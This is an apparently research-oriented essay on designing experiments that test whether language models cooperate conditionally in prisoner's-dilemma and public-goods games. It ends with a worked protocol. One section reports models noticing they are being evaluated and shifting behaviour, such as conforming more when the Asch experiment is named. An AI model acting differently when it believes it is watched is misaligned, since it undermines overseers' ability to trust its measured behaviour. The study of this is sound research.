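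Another approach, which might seem easier, is to skip the partner's record and tell the model what to believe. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a trust game in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* They asked a model how traits such as age or openness affect the amount of money people send, then had it play 50 people with different traits. They measured how well the amounts sent agreed with the ranking the model had stated, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

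| Beliefs included in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own stated beliefs | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| A slightly altered version | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| A heavily altered version | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Repeating a model's own beliefs to it helped the two Llama models but made Gemma worse. When Mannekote and colleagues imposed altered beliefs, no model followed them well, even when the change was slight. The scores are coarse because some traits have only two or three levels, and all three models are old.

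The imposed beliefs were also about how a certain kind of person gives rather than what the partner would do, so this isn't a direct test of expectations about a partner. It does suggest that telling a model "you believe that your partner will cooperate" can't replace the manipulation check. The model may repeat that sentence when asked for its prediction and still not act on it.

### Dividing the change in choice by the change in prediction

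If both the prediction and the choice change, the experimenter can estimate how strongly one depends on the other:

response to belief = change in cooperation ÷ change in stated prediction

Suppose a model sees partners with past cooperation rates of 10% and 90%. Its average prediction rises from 25% to 75%, and its own cooperation rate rises from 10% to 40%. The response is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6, so a rise of 10 percentage points in expected cooperation raises the model's own cooperation by 6 points. Dividing by the 80-point difference between the records would give 0.375, which combines how much the model's cooperation changes with its predictions and how much its predictions change with the records.

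Economists call this an *instrumental variable* estimate. The partner's record is the instrument, which shifts the player's belief but doesn't depend on the player's own disposition. Smith's lower estimate of how much beliefs affect contributions came from this method.

The estimate is useful only if the prediction changes a lot. With 100 replies per record, and if the predictions are treated as exact, the ratio in the example has a standard error of about 0.11. If the prediction rose by only 5 points, from 50% to 55%, and cooperation by 3, from 10% to 13%, the ratio would still be 0.6, but its standard error would be about 0.9. The true response could then easily be zero or more than twice the estimate.

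The calculation also relies on the strong assumption that the description affects the choice *only* through the prediction. If 10 of the 30 points in the first example came from the model rewarding a partner for a good record, the true response to belief would be 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 rather than 0.6. The stated prediction must also change as much as the belief behind it. If the model's expectation changed by 60 points but its stated prediction changed by only 50, the ratio would again be too high.

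Costa-Gomes and colleagues designed an instrument for people that nearly meets the condition. In their trust game, a random process changed the amount that the second player returned, and only the first player learned of the change. Because the change was random, it was no sign of the second player's character and gave the first player no new reason to like or reward that person. It changed only how much money the first player could expect back. The estimated effect of beliefs was significant.

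In a trust game, though, even a selfish sender should send more when they expect a higher return. The result therefore confirms that beliefs influence choices, but doesn't show that people want to match others' generosity.

An experimenter could adapt this idea to a dilemma by telling the model that a die roll will, with a stated probability, switch the partner's move to cooperation. This would raise the expected rate of cooperation without implying anything about the partner's character. But a model that reciprocates kindness has no reason to respond to a die roll, so this version would detect only motives that concern the outcome, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs.

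Comparing two instruments gives a partial check on the condition. If both affect cooperation only through the prediction, and the model responds evenly across the range, they should produce similar ratios. De Melo and colleagues varied both the partner's reputation and its face, so their last-round data allow this comparison for the older models. The reputation ratios below come from partners with a friendly face, and the face ratios come from partners with a good reputation.

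| Model | Ratio when reputation changes | Ratio when the face changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 ÷ 0.27 = 1.0 | 0.46 ÷ 0.52 = 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 ÷ 0.47 = 1.5 | 0.05 ÷ 0.37 = 0.1 |

Gemini's two ratios are nearly equal, as expected if reputation and face both affect its choice through its prediction. GPT-4o's ratios differ widely. When the partner had a good reputation and a hostile face, GPT-4o predicted cooperation at 0.63 and cooperated 95% of the time. When the partner had a bad reputation and a friendly face, its prediction was slightly lower, at 0.53, but it cooperated 28% of the time.

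The bad reputation may have made GPT-4o less willing to cooperate regardless of what it expected. Or GPT-4o may cooperate whenever its prediction exceeds about 0.6, so that small changes near that threshold affect its choice much more than large changes above it. De Melo and colleagues' data fit both explanations. Separating them requires several records between 0% and 100%, so that predictions close to the threshold occur with both good and bad descriptions.

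As with partner identities, another check is to ask the model for a full contribution schedule under each description. In an experiment on people, Bernold et al. (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured social preferences, beliefs and contributions under four framings of the game to separate effects on preferences from effects on beliefs. If a model's schedule stays the same when the description changes, the ratio is easier to trust.

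### Reading the schedule at the model's own prediction

*Instrumenting Failure* and the level-k paper judge an action by whether it is the best response to the stated belief. That standard doesn't help in a linear public goods game, because giving nothing earns a player the most whatever they believe. Fischbacher and Gächter instead compared each person's choices with that person's own schedule.

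Each of Fischbacher and Gächter's 140 participants filled in a contribution schedule and also played ten rounds, in groups that changed each round. In every round, participants stated what they thought the others would give on average. Fischbacher and Gächter looked up that number in the person's schedule and called the entry the "predicted contribution". Someone who believes the others will give 8 tokens, and whose schedule has a 5 in the row for 8, should give 5.

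If a model has the schedule slope of 0.66 from the earlier worked example and gives nothing when the others give nothing, a prediction of 6 tokens implies giving about 4, and a prediction of 15 implies giving about 10. A contribution of zero can then have quite different explanations.

| Model's prediction | Its schedule at that prediction | Its contribution | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, but rising with slope 0.66 | 0 | A conditional cooperator that expects nothing from the others |
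| 15 | 0, and 0 in every other row | 0 | A free rider |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | Not defecting from pessimism, and not following its schedule |

The third case is the hardest to interpret. The model predicts generous partners, and its schedule lists a gift of 10 tokens to such partners, but it then gives none. The schedule may have been a reaction to the numbers in the table, or the model may not have used its prediction when it made the real choice. Mannekote and colleagues found that models forecast their own actions imperfectly in a trust game, and that the errors usually grew the further ahead they had to forecast. A schedule is also a forecast of the model's own actions, so it may have similar errors.

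People don't follow their schedules exactly either. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how much weight participants gave to the contribution their schedules predicted and how much to the belief itself. If participants had followed their schedules exactly, the weights would have been 1 and 0, but they were 0.24 and 0.67. Without the 10% of participants whose schedules fitted no type, the weights were 0.44 and 0.55, and in the last five rounds they were 0.61 and 0.38.

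The participants' contributions therefore fell between their schedules and full matching. Using the overall weights for the classified participants, someone who expected others to give 15 tokens, and whose schedule listed 10 in response, would have given about 12. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that people may give extra to encourage cooperation, even in groups that change every round. A model with the same schedule and expectation that gives 0 is 10 tokens below its schedule, whereas the person would be about 2 above.

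In *Social value orientation and conditional cooperation*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2022) had 250 people play a one-shot game online and asked for their beliefs after they contributed. The schedule entry at a person's stated belief predicted their actual contribution, but whether the person counted as a conditional cooperator added little to the prediction. A researcher who runs this test on a model should therefore use the full schedule instead of the model's assigned type. Only about a quarter of the participants answered every control question correctly, so agreement between schedule and choice does not show that someone understood the game.

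If a model's predictions vary from reply to reply, the experimenter should look up each one in the schedule and then average the results. Suppose a model's schedule is to give nothing if the others average less than 12 tokens and to give 12 otherwise. If it predicts 0 in half of its replies and 20 in the other half, the schedule entries are 0 and 12, which average 6. Its average prediction is 10, and the entry for 10 is 0, so an experimenter who looked up only the average prediction would wrongly conclude that a model whose gifts average 6 tokens is more generous than its schedule.

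## Ruling out other effects of the description

A partner description may change a model's choice for reasons other than what the model expects the partner to do. The model may infer unstated details about the situation, copy its partner out of habit, or choose what it guesses the experimenter wants to see. It may also disbelieve the description, in which case its expectations won't have changed.

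### Comparing the description with a rewording

Even an edit that preserves a prompt's meaning can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they kept the gender and only paraphrased a sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the paraphrase comparison, the first rate would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

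They therefore recommend a baseline of paraphrases that change about as many words as the real manipulation. When they applied this baseline to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical models, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, fewer than the six expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The method still detected a clear gender bias when a model inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

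To test the effect of a partner's record, the experimenter can write several versions of each prompt and check that changing the record changes cooperation more than changing the wording does. The experimenter can also check the direction of the change, since rewording should raise cooperation about as often as it lowers it, while a better record should make a conditional cooperator cooperate more under nearly every wording. Measuring the effect of rewording alone would be useful for results like those of Long and Teplica, which mostly shrank after rewording.

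### When the model imagines a different situation

A language model has little information beyond the prompt, and it fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that changing one item in a prompt therefore also changes the background that the model fills in. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls this "background-reconstruction confounding". Human participants, by contrast, have lives outside the experiment that don't change with the instructions.

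Gui and Toubia had GPT-4o mini act as a grocery shopper, and they varied the price of each of 40 products across eleven levels, from zero to twice the regular price. They first asked the model to fill in details that a randomly chosen price shouldn't affect. When the price was higher, the model also reported a higher price for its last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and more days until the product expired.

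The model's purchases were also odd. They first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. Among about 1,000 people who answered the same purchase questions, demand fell as the price rose.

They trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price at $8, or that the price happens to be $8 in an ordinary shop. The right answer depends on the reading, because high prices in ordinary shops go along with other things, such as expensive competitors. No model can give the right answer for both readings from the same prompt, so more capable models won't remove the problem.

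A partner's record is ambiguous in the same way. A model that reads that a partner cooperated in 90 of 100 games may infer a friendly community where players meet again and defectors get a bad reputation. If the partner cooperated in only 10, the model may infer a crowd of strangers. Even a model that maximizes only its own payoff might then cooperate more in the first case, to protect a reputation it doesn't actually have. It would both predict more cooperation from its partner and cooperate more itself, just as a conditional cooperator would.

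Fill-in questions can detect whether a partner's record also changes the model's expectations about other parts of the game. In separate conversations, the experimenter shows the model each record and asks how likely the players are to meet again and how many others will learn of the model's choice. The answers should be the same for every record.

The experimenter can also state these facts in the prompt, but too much detail distorts the model's choices. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing brand, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, they gave the model 14 demographic facts about each shopper, and its purchase probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average. Adding a measure of how readily the person spends money cut the error to 10 points, but with 25 facts the error rose back to 20. A prompt for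 a one-shot game should therefore rule out later rounds and an audience, and add little else.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model what the experimenter is randomising. In their revised prompt, they explained that the price was drawn at random from a given range and that each customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still large.

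The revised prompt also asked the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour, while the original asked it to act as the customer. Some of the improvement may come from this change of role, which an experimenter studying the model's own choices can't make.

The remedy reveals the design to the model, and Lin warns that this may alter the process under study. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how strongly a model can react to such information. Bose ran a version of the Asch conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the subject answers. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never adopted the wrong answer when the prompt presented this as a routine group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two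 Llama models almost never conformed in either case.

Bose's prompt named the effect under study, which is riskier than revealing that the partner was drawn at random. A reasonable compromise is to tell the model that its partner comes at random from a pool with widely varying records, without explaining why. The model then has less reason to infer anything about the rest of the situation from the record. Running the experiment with and without this sentence shows whether it makes a difference.

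### When the model copies its partner out of habit

A model may follow a rule such as "do what the other player does" without considering the payoffs. Human contribution schedules face the same objection, known as confusion. De Melo and colleagues tested for such rule-following with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player the most whatever the other player does.

| Model's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
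|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 7 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

Both players earn the same in every case, so selfishness, generosity and a dislike of inequality all favour cooperating. The main reason to defect would be to punish or pressure a partner, and defecting against a defector takes 4 points from each player.

The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, but they still reacted to the partner's reputation, play and facial expression. GPT-4o's explanation for one defection was that both players had defected in the previous round and defecting again seemed "safer". Claude 3.5 Sonnet once defected because it wrongly believed this guaranteed it at least 7 points, but it would have earned 3 if the partner had defected too. Part of these models' response to reputation in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore come from matching the partner's previous move or miscalculating the payoffs.

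The three reasoning models cooperated in every round. With their reasoning effort at the minimum, they defected only once, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so against a partner that had defected four times in a row, partly to pressure it into cooperating. None of the six open-weight models reached full cooperation, so an experimenter can't assume that every recent model does.

A model that always cooperated would also pass the harmony game. The reasoning models didn't always cooperate, since they usually defected against extortionate partners in the prisoner's dilemma. But a model could still recognise the best move when that move is to cooperate, and fall back on matching its partner when the best move is to defect.

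*Cooperation Without Adaptation* includes the opposite test, a game in which cooperating helps nobody. In some of its collective-risk games, missing the target carried no risk of loss, so there was no benefit to contributing. Four of the five models kept contributing anyway, and removing loaded words such as "must" and "disaster" didn't change this. But most of the models contributed less when told that only their own cash payoff mattered.

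Comprehension questions don't reliably reveal such habits. In the same study, several models worked out which of two strategies earned more at each level of risk, yet contributed about the same amount at every level. The older models De Melo and colleagues tested had answered every quiz question correctly, including those on the rules.

### When the model guesses what the experimenter wants

A model may treat a good record as a hint that it should cooperate. It may also recognise the experiment and give the textbook result. Perrault and Wilder checked 400 responses from each model to see how often they mentioned that the situation might be a test, a simulation or otherwise artificial.

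| Version of the prompt | GLM 5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 4% |
| Choices are public | 27% | 5% |
| Model told that this is an evaluation | 46% | 29% |

GPT Sol 5.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 4 of its 400 responses across all three versions. These rates are lower bounds on awareness, because most responses didn't mention the evaluation even when the prompt stated outright that the model was in a simulated one (last row). The rates are also hard to compare across models, because only GLM's full reasoning was visible.

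Models identify the experiment far more often when asked. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its September 2026 version, gave six frontier models the instructions from 576 published simulations and asked them to infer the aim. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall and about 91% for public goods and shared-resource games. A pilot with older models had found 50.8%, but it covered only 39 papers. A model that can infer the aim when asked may not do so while playing, so these figures probably overstate how often recognition affects a choice.

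A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma whatever the partner's record may cooperate more or less overall, but the difference in its cooperation between records can still be informative. That difference becomes misleading when the model infers that the record is there to test whether it reciprocates.

An unfamiliar cover story offers some protection. When Bose replaced the lines in the Asch experiment with invented strings of symbols, naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform 39.2% of the time, about half as often as in the textbook version. De Melo and colleagues' investment story serves a similar purpose.

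The experimenter can also test how much a model's guess about the study's purpose could affect the results. Some prompts add that certain researchers expect players to cooperate more with partners who have good records, while others add that they expect players to ignore the record. If a better record raises cooperation by 40 percentage points with either addition, the model's tendency to do what researchers expect explains little of the effect. If a better record raises cooperation by 70 points with the first addition and 5 with the second, that tendency could explain most of it. The model may treat the added sentence as an instruction, so the test shows how much expectations can change its behavior, but not how much they do without the added sentence.

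Perrault and Wilder warn against dismissing a model's behaviour as unreal just because the model was acting on what it thought people wanted. Models make such inferences in ordinary use too, and the resulting behaviour has real effects. But a model that cooperates because it infers from the prompt that it should may stop when the prompt changes, even if its partner's record stays the same.

### When the model disbelieves the description

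The manipulation check will usually detect a model that rejects the stated record outright, but partial disbelief is harder to detect. A model might accept a record of 80% cooperation but find 100% implausible, so its predictions stop rising as the stated rate nears 100%. It might also repeat the stated rate as its prediction while treating the scenario as fiction. The experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation how likely the description is to be true.

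A model often has good reason to doubt what it is told. De Melo and colleagues described the partner as a participant from an online pool when it was a script, and they promised a lottery that had no consequences for a model. Long and Teplica named the wrong model as the partner, and Perrault and Wilder described a platform that doesn't exist.

Experimental economists generally avoid deceiving subjects, usually because they worry that subjects who learn of a deception will distrust the next experiment. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists avoiding deception among the principles that experiments on models should take from experiments on people.

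Papers that use deceptive designs publish the prompts word for word and explain that the partners were scripts. If this text enters the training data of later models, they may learn that a "participant from an online pool" is usually a program. The deceptive designs would then become less convincing with each generation of models, as would honest experiments with similar wording. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

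The best protection is to make the description true. The experimenter can record how real players behave in earlier games and then choose partners with different records, much as Frey and Meier used two true donation rates. A contribution schedule also avoids the problem, because the experimenter asks about possible contributions without claiming that any of them occurred.

### What each manipulation can show

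Perrault and Wilder use a causal diagram to make such assumptions explicit. Each arrow runs from a cause to what it affects. In simplified form, a partner description can reach the choice by two routes:

description → beliefs about the partner → benefit to the model from cooperating → choice

description → beliefs about the partner → concern for the partner → choice

The partner description can affect cooperation in two ways. It can change the indirect benefits the model expects from cooperating, such as later repayment or help for a partner with the same goals. It can also change how much the model values the partner's interests for their own sake. The model's direct payoff from each option also influences its choice, but doesn't depend on the description.

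Experimenters can change the payoffs, the conditions that make cooperation profitable (such as reputation or repeated play), or the information about the partner. Perrault and Wilder describe four ways to use these changes, each supporting a different conclusion.

| Experiment | If the model's choice responds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Make choices public, with the same partner | It cooperates partly for later benefits | No sign that reputation matters |
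| Let it give the partner something pleasant but of little later use, such as preferred tasks | It has some concern for the partner | No sign of concern at that price |
| Change the partner, but not how useful cooperating is | Concern depends on the partner | Nothing, as it may value both partners equally |
| Change the partner and how useful cooperating is | Either route could be responsible | Evidence against a role for later benefits |

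In a repeated game, a partner's record, such as de Melo and colleagues' reputation label, belongs in the last row because it also changes what the model can gain from later rounds. In a one-shot linear dilemma with an independent partner, cooperating brings no later benefit regardless of the partner's record, so the experiment belongs in the third row. If the model responds to the record there, this suggests that its concern for the partner, or a related motive such as fairness, depends on how the partner behaves.

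This conclusion holds only if the diagram has no missing arrows, and each of the other effects in this section would change the diagram. If the model imagines future interactions with the partner, the one-shot game becomes a repeated one again. Habit and a tendency to please add an arrow from the description directly to the choice. If the model doesn't believe the description, that removes the arrow from the description to the model's beliefs. Perrault and Wilder therefore advise combining several designs that rest on different assumptions.

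### A worked protocol

The following protocol applies these controls to a single model. It uses three games built from the same four numbers, so that the prompts can be almost identical. The table shows the model's points, and the games are symmetric.

| Choices | Dilemma | Harmony game | Waste game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Only the model cooperates | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 15 | 11 | 7 |
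| Both defect | 7 | 3 | 7 |

In the dilemma, cooperating loses the model 4 points and gives its partner 8, whatever the partner does. In the harmony game, cooperating earns the model 4 points and its partner 8. In the waste game, cooperating loses the model 4 points and gives its partner nothing.

The researcher first gives other AI models a variety of instructions and has each play 100 one-shot dilemmas against strangers, then picks six that cooperated in about 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of their games. Six versions of the prompt each include the true record of one of these partners, and a seventh omits the record. In the prompt, the researcher explains that the partner is a different AI model, was drawn at random and decides independently. The researcher also explains that there will be no later games and that no future partner will learn of the choice. The prompt sets no goal and calls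 the actions "green" and "blue", and the researcher swaps the colours in half of the runs. Afterwards, the researcher plays out the games with the real partners.

Each of the seven versions has ten wordings, and each wording gets 20 replies, for a total of 1,400 choices in the dilemma. Another 1,400 conversations use the same descriptions but contain only a prediction question: "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the other player will choose green?"

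The controls need only the worst and the best record, or 400 replies each. There are six of them:

- the harmony game
- the waste game
- the dilemma with a sentence that some researchers expect players to respond to the record
- the dilemma with a sentence that some researchers expect players to ignore it
- the dilemma without the sentence about the random draw
- the questions about later meetings and who will learn of the choice

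This brings the total to 5,200 short replies. The analysis should compare the two records within each wording and then average the ten differences because, as Lin points out, repeated replies from one model are not independent participants. If cooperation is near 50%, sampling noise alone gives each difference a standard error of about 16 percentage points and the average of the ten a standard error of about 5. Trying many prompts and reporting the best one is easy and tempting, so the researcher should register the prompts and the following criteria before the first run.

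| Interpretation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Predictions rise well above 50% with the record, but cooperation in the dilemma doesn't rise |
| Free rider | It often cooperates in the dilemma but not in the waste game |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperation falls as the record and the predictions get worse |
| Sensitivity to wording | The better record raises cooperation under nearly every wording |
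| Imagined background | Answers about later meetings and who will learn of the choice don't vary with the record |
| Habitual matching | It always cooperates in the harmony game and never in the waste game |
| Guessing what the experimenter wants | The two opposite expectations leave the effect of the record unchanged |
| Disbelief | Predictions closely follow the stated records |

Results will often be mixed. Suppose the model's prediction rises from 10% to 80% between the worst and the best record, while its cooperation rises from 5% to 55% in the dilemma and from 0% to 15% in the waste game. About 15 of the 50 points in the dilemma could then come from habit or from the wording of the record. Only the other 35 seem to depend on what cooperating does for the partner, so the estimated response to belief falls from 0.71 (50 ÷ 70) to 0.5 (35 ÷ 70).
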